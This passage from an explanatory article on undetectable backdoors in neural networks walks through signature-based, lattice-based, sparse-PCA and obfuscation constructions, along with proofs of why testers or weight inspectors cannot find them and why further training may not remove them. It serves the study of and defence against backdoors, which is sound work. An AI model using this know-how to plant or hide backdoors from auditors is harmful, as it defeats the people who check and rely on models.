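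These replies are convincing for a power grid, where engineers have good equations and can measure the current, but weaker for a general-purpose assistant. A world model broad enough to cover everything people might do with the assistant's answers would probably allow some disaster after almost any answer, so the verifier would reject every useful system. A narrower model would avoid this, but nobody can prove that it includes everything that matters.

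Since 2024, the verifier has become much easier to build. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the competition, with 3,108 problems settled and no penalties. AI systems have also found major mathematical proofs that computers can check, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This supports the defenders' expectation that AI would make proofs easier to produce. Progress on the other two components, the world model and the specification, is harder to see. The power grid and drone problems can be verified because someone could write down the physics and the limits in advance, but a general-purpose assistant still has no accepted world model or specification for a verifier to use.

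## How can a backdoor be hidden from anyone who can only query the model?

A customer who buys a trained network may check it only by testing it. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires Snoogle, a fictional company, to train a network that approves or refuses loan applications based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount. The bank tests the network on applications it has held back, finds it accurate, and starts using it. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor and now sells a "profile-cleaning" service. For a fee, it tells applicants how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank approves the loan.

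The held-back applications don't contain these changes, so the bank's accuracy check misses the backdoor. The bank could also try altered applications, choosing each one based on the model's earlier answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient strategy of this kind can find the backdoor if one-way functions exist.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two algorithms that take the same training data. Train, the honest one, returns a network f. Backdoor returns a network g and a secret key. As before, Activate uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby x′ such that g(x′) ≠ g(x). All three algorithms must be efficient.

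Train and Backdoor also receive a number n, the security parameter, which sets how hard the backdoor should be to find. A tester A sends inputs to a network, sees the outputs, and finally outputs 1 if it judges that the network has a backdoor. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every polynomial-time tester,

|Pr[Aᵍ = 1] − Pr[Aᶠ = 1]|

is negligible in n, where the superscript marks the network that A queries. White-box undetectability requires the same when A also receives the weights.

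The definition compares Backdoor with Train, so it implies only that g seems no worse than an honestly trained network, not that g is good. If Train reliably produces accurate networks, Backdoor must too, because measuring accuracy on fresh examples is itself an efficient test.

### A check that almost no input passes

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple version that uses no cryptography. It treats the input as a string of bits divided into n groups. Snoogle picks a secret pattern of n bits at random. For each group, the altered network computes 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. If the n results match the pattern, one designated input bit determines the output. Otherwise the network behaves exactly as before.

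Suppose n = 3 and the secret pattern is 101. An application whose groups give 100 does not match, but flipping any one bit in the third group changes the result to 101. In general, a match requires at most n flips, and setting the output may require one more.

Any one input from someone who doesn't know the pattern has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching it. Until the first match, every answer is the same as the original network's, so earlier answers give no hint about the pattern. A tester who sends q inputs therefore finds a match with probability at most q/2ⁿ. With n = 2048, the value that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, this is practically zero for any feasible q. Hiding a backdoor from someone who can only query the model thus requires no unproven assumption.

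In this version, the secret leaks easily. Anyone who reads the network can see the pattern and use the backdoor. A customer who knows how the groups are formed can work out the whole pattern from a single cleaned application and start competing with Snoogle. Digital signatures solve both problems.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a string of bits that shows who approved a message. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) explains that the signer produces signatures with a private key, and anyone can verify them with the matching public key.

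A toy scheme for signing a single bit shows how a one-way function F makes this possible. The signer picks two random numbers, r₀ and r₁, keeps them secret, and publishes F(r₀) and F(r₁). To sign the bit 1, the signer reveals r₁, and anyone can apply F to it and compare the result with the published value. Forging a signature on the bit 0 would require finding a number that F maps to F(r₀), which means inverting F. This scheme can sign only one bit, once, but cryptographers had proved by 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build a scheme for signing many long messages.

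A forger receives the public key and may request signatures on any messages. It wins if it produces a valid pair of message and signature that it did not receive, even if the message is meaningless or the signature is a new one on a message already signed. In a strongly unforgeable scheme, every polynomial-time forger has only a negligible chance of winning.

### The signature-based backdoor

Snoogle trains an honest network f and generates a pair of keys. It then treats every input x as having three parts: a main part w, a single bit b, and a string s as long as a signature. The network g works as follows:

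- If s is a valid signature on (w, b), output b.
- Otherwise, output f(x).

The network g contains only the public key, and Snoogle keeps the private one. To get an application approved, Snoogle leaves w unchanged, sets b to "approve", and replaces s with its signature on (w, b). If signatures are m bits long, this changes at most m + 1 bits.

The theorem assumes that the input has room for a signature, but a loan amount is too short to hold one. Any amount up to $1 million, in cents, fits into 27 bits. If signatures were that short, the bank could find a valid one by trying all 134 million possibilities. *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) describes Ed25519, a widely used scheme whose signatures have 512 bits. The example of changing the last digits of a loan amount is therefore a simplification, and a real loan application would need many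 more details that Snoogle could change without attracting attention.

### Why queries do not help

If the same tester runs on f and on g with the same random choices, the two runs are identical until the tester sends an input with a valid signature, because f and g agree on all other inputs. The tester's advantage is therefore at most the probability that it sends such an input.

Suppose an efficient tester could, with more than negligible probability, find an input that triggers the backdoor. A forger with only the public key could then use the tester to forge a signature. The forger trains an honest network f, answers all of the tester's queries with f, and checks each query against the public key. The first query that passes contains a valid signature that the owner of the private key never produced. Training, answering and checking all take polynomial time, so the forger is efficient,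 which contradicts the security of the signature scheme.

The argument still holds if the forger gives the tester all the weights of g, since these reveal only the public key. So even someone who has both networks in full cannot efficiently find an input on which they differ. f and g must therefore have almost the same accuracy on real applications. If they often disagreed there, drawing applications at random would soon produce a forged signature.

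Random testing would almost certainly miss the backdoor. An Ed25519 signature has two halves of 256 bits each. For a given message and first half, at most one second half satisfies the verification equation, so a random string is valid with probability at most 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. A tester who sent a trillion random inputs per second for 14 billion years would have a chance of about 4 in 10⁴⁸ of triggering the backdoor. Passing all those tests still would not protect the bank, because Snoogle's customers don't choose their applications at random.

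Some attacks forge signatures faster than guessing, but they start from the public key, which a tester limited to queries does not have. Ed25519 is designed so that even these attacks take about 2¹²⁸ operations, or around 10¹⁹ years at a trillion per second. A large quantum computer could break Ed25519, but the theorem applies to any strongly unforgeable scheme.

### Why customers cannot copy the trick

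Snoogle also needs to stop its customers from reselling the service. The signature in a cleaned application is valid only for that application, so a customer can't reuse it for someone else's. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) contrasts this with a backdoor activated by a single secret value. Anyone who sees that value once can create many triggered inputs.

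Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two attackers, a customer and an outsider. Both have the network g, but only the customer can ask Snoogle to add the backdoor trigger to any number of inputs. Each tries to produce an adversarial example for g, and the customer may not reuse Snoogle's examples. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient customer, there is an efficient outsider who does at least as well, up to a negligible difference.

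The proof has two cases, depending on whether the successful customer's new example contains a valid signature. If it does, the customer has forged that signature. The signature scheme must be strongly unforgeable, because otherwise the customer might turn a purchased signature into a different one on the same application. If the example contains no valid signature, the signature check played no part in producing it, and the outsider could have found it too, by generating a new pair of keys, putting the new public key into g, and producing all of the "purchased" examples without Snoogle.

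The definition has to be comparative because ordinary networks, like the perceptron, have adversarial examples that anyone may be able to find, and an applicant who can find one does not need Snoogle. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) criticizes the 2022 paper for not analyzing whether outsiders can find adversarial examples as strong as the ones the backdoor provides. The key is most useful when Train produces networks with no adversarial examples of their own, because then nobody without the key can efficiently create new ones for g.

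Undetectability, unlike non-replicability, holds only against testers who have never seen a triggered input. The bank will eventually have such inputs in its records. If it investigated a suspicious approval, it could find that changing almost any detail of the application reversed the decision. This fragility would justify looking further but wouldn't prove there was a backdoor, because ordinary adversarial examples can be fragile too.

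### Can further training remove the backdoor?

The bank might train the network further on its own data, hoping to disturb anything hidden in it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a tiny change in that weight would affect the loss. If no such change would affect the loss, training leaves the network as it is. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a network persistent.

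"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any network of threshold units has an equivalent that is persistent, meaning that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. A threshold unit is a perceptron that outputs 1 or 0 and can have a threshold other than zero. The persistent network consists of three identical copies of the original side by side, plus a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in one copy, by any amount, can flip only that copy's vote, and the other two are still a majority. The final unit compares the number of votes with 1.5, but since the copies always agree, any threshold between 0 and 3 would give the same result. A small change to any single weight therefore leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero for any data and any loss computed from the outputs. The new network is about three times as large as the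 original and one layer deeper.

This theorem does not depend on cryptography, but its assumptions are narrow. Developers rarely train networks of threshold units by gradient descent, because the output of such a unit jumps between 0 and 1 and its derivative is zero almost everywhere, even without the extra copies. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that change weights regardless of their effect on the output, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so alters all three copies at once. A bank would also have good reason to be suspicious if training had no effect at all on its network.

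Goldwasser and colleagues also give an informal argument that is closer to practice. If the check ends in a ReLU that is on only for valid signatures, it is off for all of the bank's data, so gradient descent does not change the weights inside the check while the rest of the network trains normally. This assumes that the bank's data contain no valid signatures, which could be false if the bank trains on applications from Snoogle's customers.

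Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, use the same kind of check for legitimate purposes, such as proving who owns a model or restricting it to authorized users. They note that fine-tuning does not remove the check, but training a new model on the old one's answers produces a copy without it. The copy lacks the check because ordinary answers contain no trace of it, which is also why the tester cannot detect it.

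### What someone who opens the model can see

The construction's main limit is that it hides the backdoor only from people who don't inspect the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights may be able to tell that the network has a backdoor. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Michael Kim, one of Goldwasser's coauthors, says that the check could be separate code attached to the network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the check as easy to discover by inspecting the weights. Hiding the check from such an inspection requires different mathematics.

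An inspector who finds the check can remove it but cannot use the backdoor, because the public key only verifies signatures and cannot create them. In the simple version with the secret pattern, the inspector could do both.

Many customers cannot inspect the model they use. A bank without its own experts may leave the network's design to the supplier, and then it has no honest design to compare with the delivered one. A customer who can reach a model only through the provider's website never receives the weights, and cannot rule out a backdoor of this kind with any amount of testing.

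## Can a backdoor stay hidden from someone who reads every weight?

Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a backdoor in which the supplier trains the network as agreed and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Unlike the signature check, this backdoor adds nothing to the network for an inspector to find. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even given all the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

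### Tampering only with the random numbers

The construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 for training networks with one hidden layer. Hidden unit i computes

cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, gᵢ is a vector of random weights from a standard Gaussian distribution, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Training never changes these random numbers. It only decides how much each unit counts in a weighted sum, and the sign of that sum is the network's answer.

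A dishonest supplier picks a secret vector s and draws every gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. To use the backdoor, an attacker adds s to the input. Suppose gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1 for one unit, so the unit outputs cos(0.2π), or about 0.81. If gᵢ · s is 3.5, adding s raises 0.1 to 3.6, and the output becomes cos(7.2π), or about −0.81. Three full turns leave a cosine unchanged, and the remaining half turn reverses its sign. The same happens in every unit, so the weighted sum changes sign and the network gives the opposite answer. This works for every input whose sum is not extremely close to zero.

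### Learning with errors

An inspector looking for this backdoor has to decide whether the vectors gᵢ are ordinary Gaussian vectors or have a hidden relation to some unknown s. The evidence that this is hard comes from the learning with errors (LWE) problem.

In LWE, someone keeps a list of whole numbers secret and publishes random linear equations about them, with small errors in the results. The arithmetic is modulo a number q, so only the remainder after division by q counts. With q = 17 and the secret (3, 5), the coefficients (4, 7) give 12 + 35 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17, and the published result might be 14. If the results were exact, anyone could find the secret by adding and subtracting equations to eliminate the unknowns. But each elimination step also combines the errors, and with hundreds of unknowns they soon become too large for this method to recover the secret. Even telling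 the published results from random numbers appears to be hard.

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced a version with real numbers, known as CLWE. Each sample is a pair (y, z) with

z = γ(y · w) + e (mod 1).

Here y is a public vector of n Gaussian random numbers, w is a secret vector of length 1, γ is a fixed number of at least 2√n, and e is a small Gaussian error. "Mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The task is to distinguish these pairs from ones in which z is a random number between 0 and 1. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for this task would give an efficient quantum algorithm for hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, then showed without a quantum step that CLWE is at least as hard as ordinary LWE.

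A cosine unit responds to the hidden direction because a cosine also works modulo 1, meaning that adding a whole number of turns doesn't change its value. The supplier uses only vectors y for which z is close to ½ and sets s = γw, so y · s is always close to a half-integer, as the backdoor requires.

These vectors lie in thin parallel layers, 1/γ apart, which Bruna and colleagues call "Gaussian pancakes". With n = 100 and γ = 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, whereas an ordinary Gaussian vector varies by about 1 in every direction. No vector is more than about 0.025 from the nearest layer, so the weights look ordinary. A histogram of the weights along w would look like a comb, but someone who doesn't know w would have far too many directions to try. Looking for a direction with unusual variance doesn't help either, because the variance along w is almost exactly the same as for ordinary Gaussian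 vectors.

The small errors are essential because without them the layers are perfectly thin, and *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) shows that the LLL lattice algorithm can then recover the hidden direction in polynomial time from only n + 1 vectors.

The proof that the backdoor is undetectable starts by supposing that an inspector could efficiently recognize backdoored networks. Anyone with a set of vectors of unknown origin could then use them as first-layer weights, train the rest of the network honestly, and give the result to the inspector. The inspector's answer would show whether the vectors came from hidden layers, which is assumed to be hard to determine.

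### How much power does the key give?

If the secret vector s involved all 10,000 inputs of a network, its length would be at least 2√10,000 = 200. That is twice the length of a typical input with entries of about 1, so the trigger would be easy to notice. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore spread s over a small random selection of the inputs and leave the weights for the other inputs ordinary. With 100 selected inputs, the trigger has a length of 20, but the inspector then faces a hidden-direction problem in 100 dimensions instead of 10,000, which is easier.

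The length of the trigger grows roughly as d^ε, where d is the number of inputs and the supplier can choose any small ε above zero. Goldwasser and colleagues put natural adversarial examples at a distance of about √d. With 10,000 inputs and ε = 1/4, that distance is about 100, while the backdoor trigger has a length of about 10, or 20 with the exact constant.

The comparison makes the backdoor look more useful than it is. The √d comes from a general theorem that almost every input has an adversarial example within about that distance, but many networks have much closer ones. For the perceptron with 10,000 weights, a change of one or two units was usually enough. Bogdanov and colleagues report that an attacker without the key to the cosine network can also efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this.

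By a rough calculation, moving the input a distance of 1 in a random direction changes gᵢ · x by about 1 in a typical hidden unit, which is a full turn of the cosine. Averaged over all directions, the weighted sum falls to about e^(−2π²), or three billionths, of its original value. Positive and negative sums must therefore nearly cancel, so unless the sums are all tiny, an attacker should find a step that reverses the answer within a few random tries. The trigger is 10 or 20 times as long as such a step. Its remaining advantage is that one fixed vector works on nearly every input without any search.

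The proof of undetectability is still correct, but this backdoor is a poor product for Snoogle because customers could copy it. Subtracting an original application from its altered version gives s, which reverses any other decision too. A bank that obtained such a pair could also prove the tampering by checking that gᵢ · s is close to a half-integer for every unit, which would almost never happen with honestly chosen random weights.

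The first layer must also keep the random weights the supplier sampled. In most networks, training changes all the initial random weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive such training.

### A version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a simple ReLU network. Each hidden unit computes max(0, gᵢ · x), and the network answers "yes" if the average over all units exceeds a threshold. Here the supplier draws the weights gᵢ with extra variance in a secret direction v, for example a variance of 2 instead of 1.

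Finding such a direction is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). PCA looks for the directions in which data vary most, and the sparse version looks for one that involves only a few coordinates, here at most about √d. If the network has as many hidden units as inputs, random weights with no backdoor already have a variance of nearly 4 in some direction by chance, so a planted variance of 2 doesn't stand out. Trying every sparse direction would reveal it but would take too long. The belief that no efficient method works rests on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns finding a large clique hidden in a random graph.

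To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of v to the input. For inputs of length 1, gᵢ · x has a variance of 1, and the average unit outputs about 0.40. Adding 3v raises the variance to about 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 and the average output to 1.74, well above a threshold of 1. Here too, an outsider can do nearly as well without the key, because adding a vector of length 3 in almost any other direction raises the variance to 10 and the average output to 1.26, which also exceeds the threshold.

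Two backdoor constructions from 2026 target pretrained image classifiers, and one of them relies on experiments. For the other, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) uses the hardness of sparse PCA to prove that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the original with random noise added to its weights.

### A backdoor that is hard to detect even with unlimited time

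Bogdanov and colleagues make the comparison with outsiders part of their definition. Their backdoor also has a different effect from Snoogle's. Snoogle makes the network treat two similar inputs differently, whereas this backdoor makes two distant inputs look almost the same to the network. The strength of the backdoor is a ratio of two distances between outputs:

strength = (smallest distance an efficient outsider can find) / (largest distance between any input and its triggered version).

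The outsider can read all the weights and choose any two different inputs. A strength above 1 means the key holder can make outputs agree more closely than any efficient outsider can. An outsider with unlimited time could find the key by exhaustive search, so the limit on computing time matters for strength, though not for detection.

The theorem covers networks with n inputs that satisfy three constraints:

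- The first layer has m units, far fewer than n, with Gaussian random weights that training never changes.
- The later layers stretch all distances by similar factors. Their distortion β is the largest such factor divided by the smallest.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random compression of the kind required in the first layer roughly preserves the distances between data points, so that constraint is less odd than it may seem. The other two constraints are needed for security. If inputs could be any real numbers, an outsider could use elimination to find a change to the input that has no effect on the first layer's output, because the layer has more inputs than units. If later layers could erase differences, an outsider might find two inputs that differ after the first layer but produce the same output later. An ordinary ReLU erases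 differences between negative numbers, so these networks use a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01.

To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret vector z whose entries are each +1 or −1 at random. For each unit in the first layer, the trainer draws ordinary Gaussian weights a and a tiny random number b, and then replaces a with

a − ((a · z − b)/n) z.

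The new weights satisfy a · z = b exactly. With n = 10,000, a · z is typically about 100 before the correction, so each weight moves by only about 0.01. To use the backdoor, the key holder adds z to an input. This moves the input by a distance of 100 but changes each first-layer unit by only its tiny b, so the later layers receive almost the same numbers.

Honest networks almost always have vectors like z too. There are 2ⁿ candidates, and if b is at least about √n/2^(n/m), many of them work for a random first layer. The dishonest trainer's method produces each first layer with probability proportional to the number of such vectors it has. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little between random layers, so backdoored layers have almost the same distribution as honest ones. The dishonest trainer differs from an honest one mainly in knowing such a vector.

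### Working out the distance and the strength

Up to constants and logarithms, the theorem gives a statistical distance of √(m/n) between honest and backdoored networks. This is the largest advantage that any test can have, however slow. If certain lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β).

For n = 10,000 and m = 200, the distance is √0.02, or about 0.14. Since n/m is 50, the strength is 2⁵⁰/(1,414 × β), or about 8 × 10¹¹/β.

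A distance of 0.14 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. If half of all networks had a backdoor, an inspector with this advantage would judge 57% of them correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Including the logarithm that this calculation leaves out would roughly double the distance, to 0.28.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe an efficient test that comes close to the limit by summing the squares of the first-layer weights. In an honest network with these dimensions, the total is about 2,000,000, with a standard deviation of 2,000. The backdoor removes nearly all of each unit's weight in the direction z, which lowers the total by about 200. For a single network, this shift of a tenth of a standard deviation gives an advantage of only about 0.04. An inspector who received 1,000 independently backdoored networks from the same supplier could add up their totals, which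 would increase the shift to about three standard deviations.

A smaller m makes the backdoor stronger and harder to detect, but the first layer then keeps less information about the input. The backdoor's strength also depends on the distortion β. With the usual leaky factor of 0.01, each layer can multiply β by 100 even if its weights cause no distortion. By the formula above, five such layers leave a strength of about 80, and six leave 0.8, which is too low for the theorem to guarantee any advantage. But with m = 100, even ten layers leave a strength of about 10⁷.

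Numerical precision also limits the backdoor. At n = 10,000 and m = 200, the theorem uses values of b around 10⁻¹³. Ordinary 32-bit weights carry about seven significant digits, and simply rounding the weights to that precision would change each a · z by a few millionths, far more than b. A backdoor as strong as the theorem allows therefore needs more precise weights or carefully chosen rounding.

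### The demonstration on pictures of clothes

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 grayscale pictures of clothing, each 28 × 28 pixels. Their network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar pictures. They did not build a classifier directly because reducing the output to ten categories would erase differences between pictures and violate the constraint on later layers. A linear classifier applied to the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints still allow useful learning.

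In their example, they made a picture of an ankle boot grayer, then added a scaled-up z; the graying kept every pixel within the permitted range. Making pictures grayer in this way lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 86.5%. The network placed the altered boot much closer to the original than it placed another ankle boot.

The demonstration shows that the method is easy to carry out, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a network of this size. The first layer has 256 units, so √(m/n) is about 0.57 and the formula for strength gives about 0.02/β. Bogdanov and colleagues can choose a smaller b to make the outputs agree far more closely than this, but an honest network would then probably have no vector that works as well, and the proof of statistical closeness fails. They leave an exact estimate of the distance for future work.

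Their tests on a single layer have the same limitation. With 100 inputs and 10 to 30 units, the planted vector gave outputs of around 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three other search methods reached 0.03 to 0.13. The planted vector's outputs were hundreds of millions of times smaller, a far larger gap than the theorem promises for such a layer. LLL could find the planted vector when the vector's output was extremely small, so the trainer cannot reduce b without limit. Between the two extremes there may be backdoors that only slow tests can detect, but nobody has proved this.

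The key holder's control is also narrower than Snoogle's. The key holder can add z, or a moderate multiple of it, to any input, but z looks like random noise. A system that compares images and raises an alarm when they differ could miss an image covered with this pattern. The key does not let its holder turn a refused loan into an approved one, because the altered application gets nearly the same output as the original. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a legitimate use for z, which is to prove who trained a model. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can then run the model on z and on an all-zero input to check that the outputs nearly match.

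### Hiding the check by obfuscation

Another approach is to keep an explicit check like Snoogle's and make the whole network unreadable. Indistinguishability obfuscation efficiently rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs have the same length and give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from.

This guarantee doesn't apply directly to a backdoor, because a network with a working backdoor behaves differently from the original on triggered inputs. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues noted that obfuscation alone did not seem to be enough. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* solved this problem in 2024 with a pseudorandom generator. This is an efficient function G that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from random.

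Suppose G turns 128 bits into 256. The proof compares three programs, each of which the supplier would obfuscate before delivery:

- Honest: the trained network, padded to the same length as the other two.
- Dead check: the network plus a rule that changes the output if G(t) = r, where t is part of the input and r is a truly random string of 256 bits.
- Live check: the same program, but with r = G(k) for a secret key k.

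G has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a random r is almost certainly not one of them. In that case, the rule in the dead-check program never applies and the program behaves exactly like the honest one, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The dead-check and live-check programs differ only in whether r is random or comes from G, which no efficient test can detect. So nobody can efficiently tell the live-check program from the honest one, although anyone who knows k can change its output. To stop customers from reusing k, the rule also requires a valid digital signature on the rest of the input.

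The supplier applies this to a neural network by converting it into a circuit of simple logic gates, adding the rule, obfuscating the circuit and converting it back into a network. The key and the signature go into the least significant bits of the input numbers, so the trigger can be arbitrarily small. The paper's method for language models assumes the key can be hidden in ordinary text, for example as a pattern of deliberate typos, and does not protect against copying.

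The construction covers far more kinds of network than the others, but it is "purely theoretical". It runs in polynomial time, yet Bogdanov and colleagues describe known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation as far too inefficient for practical use.

The theorem also compares the backdoored network with one that an honest supplier has obfuscated in the same way, and almost nobody trains networks like that. The 2024 paper argues that companies have a reason to obfuscate their networks, because readable weights can reveal trade secrets or private training data. But a bank could insist on an unobfuscated network, and a supplier who delivered an obfuscated one anyway would reveal that a backdoor existed, or at least arouse suspicion, before anyone ran a test.

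## How secure are the hardness assumptions behind these results?

The proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden rely on problems that researchers believe are hard but have not proved hard. benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, points out that the same is true of practically all cryptography. Even a proof that one-way functions exist would have to settle P versus NP along the way. The backdoors rely on different problems, and each would lose something different if its assumption turned out to be false:

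| Backdoor | Assumption | What may fail without it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | One-way functions exist | Customers could copy the trick, and anyone who reads the weights could use it | A check for a secret pattern still escapes every tester who can only query the network |
| Cosine network with a secret direction | Learning with errors is hard, which rests on unstructured lattice problems | An efficient test of the weights could detect it | The trigger still works |
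| ReLU network with extra variance in a secret direction | Finding a planted clique is hard | An efficient test of the weights could detect it | The trigger still works |
| Secret vector that barely changes the output (2026) | Unstructured lattice problems are hard | Outsiders could find inputs as good as the key holder's | Backdoored and honest networks are statistically close |
| Check inside an obfuscated network | Several assumptions at once, including one about pairing groups | An efficient test of the weights could detect it | The trigger still works |

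The signature check has the safest assumption, which is that one-way functions exist. They exist if factoring is hard or if any of the other assumptions in the table holds, so every candidate would have to fail for the assumption to be false. Obfuscation is the least secure, because it needs several assumptions and fails if any one of them does. Suppose each assumption had an independent 10% chance of failing. Five candidates for a one-way function would all fail with probability 1 in 100,000, while a construction that needed three assumptions would fail with probability 27%. Real failures are not independent, since one new method could break several schemes, but the signature check would still be safer than obfuscation.

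For the 2026 backdoor, Bogdanov and colleagues proved statistical closeness without any assumption. They use the assumed hardness of lattice problems only to show that outsiders cannot do as well as the key holder, and this result could fail partially. In the network with 10,000 inputs and 200 first-layer units, the key holder's vector changes each unit by about 10⁻¹³. The assumption implies that no efficient outsider can keep every change much below 1. An efficient algorithm that reached 10⁻⁶ without the key would disprove the assumption, but the key holder's changes would still be about ten million times smaller.

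### What AI systems found in 2026

Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper that neural networks had not compromised any standardized cryptographic scheme and were not expected to. By December, AI models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, though not in the lattice problems behind this backdoor.

In the first major result, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview worked for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that the work needed to recover a secret key in HAWK's smallest test version fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) says such an attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and watch it recover keys. HAWK's designers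 withdrew the scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also describes a new attack on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher, and says neither finding affects systems in use.

The theorem about signature-based backdoors works with any strongly unforgeable scheme, so breaking HAWK does not affect it. A break would matter to a supplier who had already delivered networks containing a HAWK check, because the supplier could not replace the check afterwards. If the attack were practical for the version used, an inspector who found the public key in the weights could forge signatures and use the backdoor.

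Anthropic's lattice papers of November 30 come closer to the assumptions in the table. Lattice cryptography can be structured or unstructured. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of a US standard for exchanging keys, is structured. It uses a 512 × 512 grid of numbers, in which 1,024 numbers determine all the rest by a fixed rule. This structure makes keys smaller but gives attackers a pattern to exploit. In an unstructured lattice, all the numbers are independent.

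One of the four papers gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. It takes roughly n^(log n) steps, a number that grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

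The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, saw Anthropic's results before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream unstructured lattice systems, with or without a quantum computer, and that some of its other results strengthen the theoretical foundation of these systems. The panel considers this meaningful evidence that the systems are secure. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

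The cosine network and the 2026 backdoor both depend on unstructured lattices, so none of these attacks applies to them. The absence of a quantum attack matters particularly for the cosine network, because its original security proof converts a successful inspector into a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. A failed search for attacks is more reassuring the harder Anthropic looked. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what attacks they tried, which systems withstood them and how much effort they spent on each.

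A quasi-polynomial attack on unstructured lattices would undermine the 2026 theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues only in its single-unit version. That version assumes that the lattice problems resist even algorithms much slower than polynomial time, and the attack would make this assumption false. The version with many first-layer units assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problems, so it would survive an attack that takes n^(log n) time, which is not polynomial.

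Planted clique, which none of these findings concerns, has long had a quasi-polynomial attack on ordinary computers. In a random graph of n nodes where each pair is connected with probability ½, cliques of more than about 2 log₂ n nodes almost never arise by chance. An inspector can therefore try every group of about that size, and any clique found is almost certainly part of the planted one. For 1,000 nodes this means about 3 × 10⁴¹ groups of 20, which is too many to check. Even so, the backdoor in the ReLU network is less secure to begin with than the lattice-based ones.

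### The weaknesses that the companies have not described

In a joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies say these weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected schemes and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

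Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued three days earlier. The NSA told organizations to check their systems for a list of algorithms that includes Ed25519's family of signatures, most elliptic curves with short keys, and pairing-based cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, and that RSA, which the list omits, may be fine for now. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who was briefed on the discovery, telling people to assume that the discovery affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

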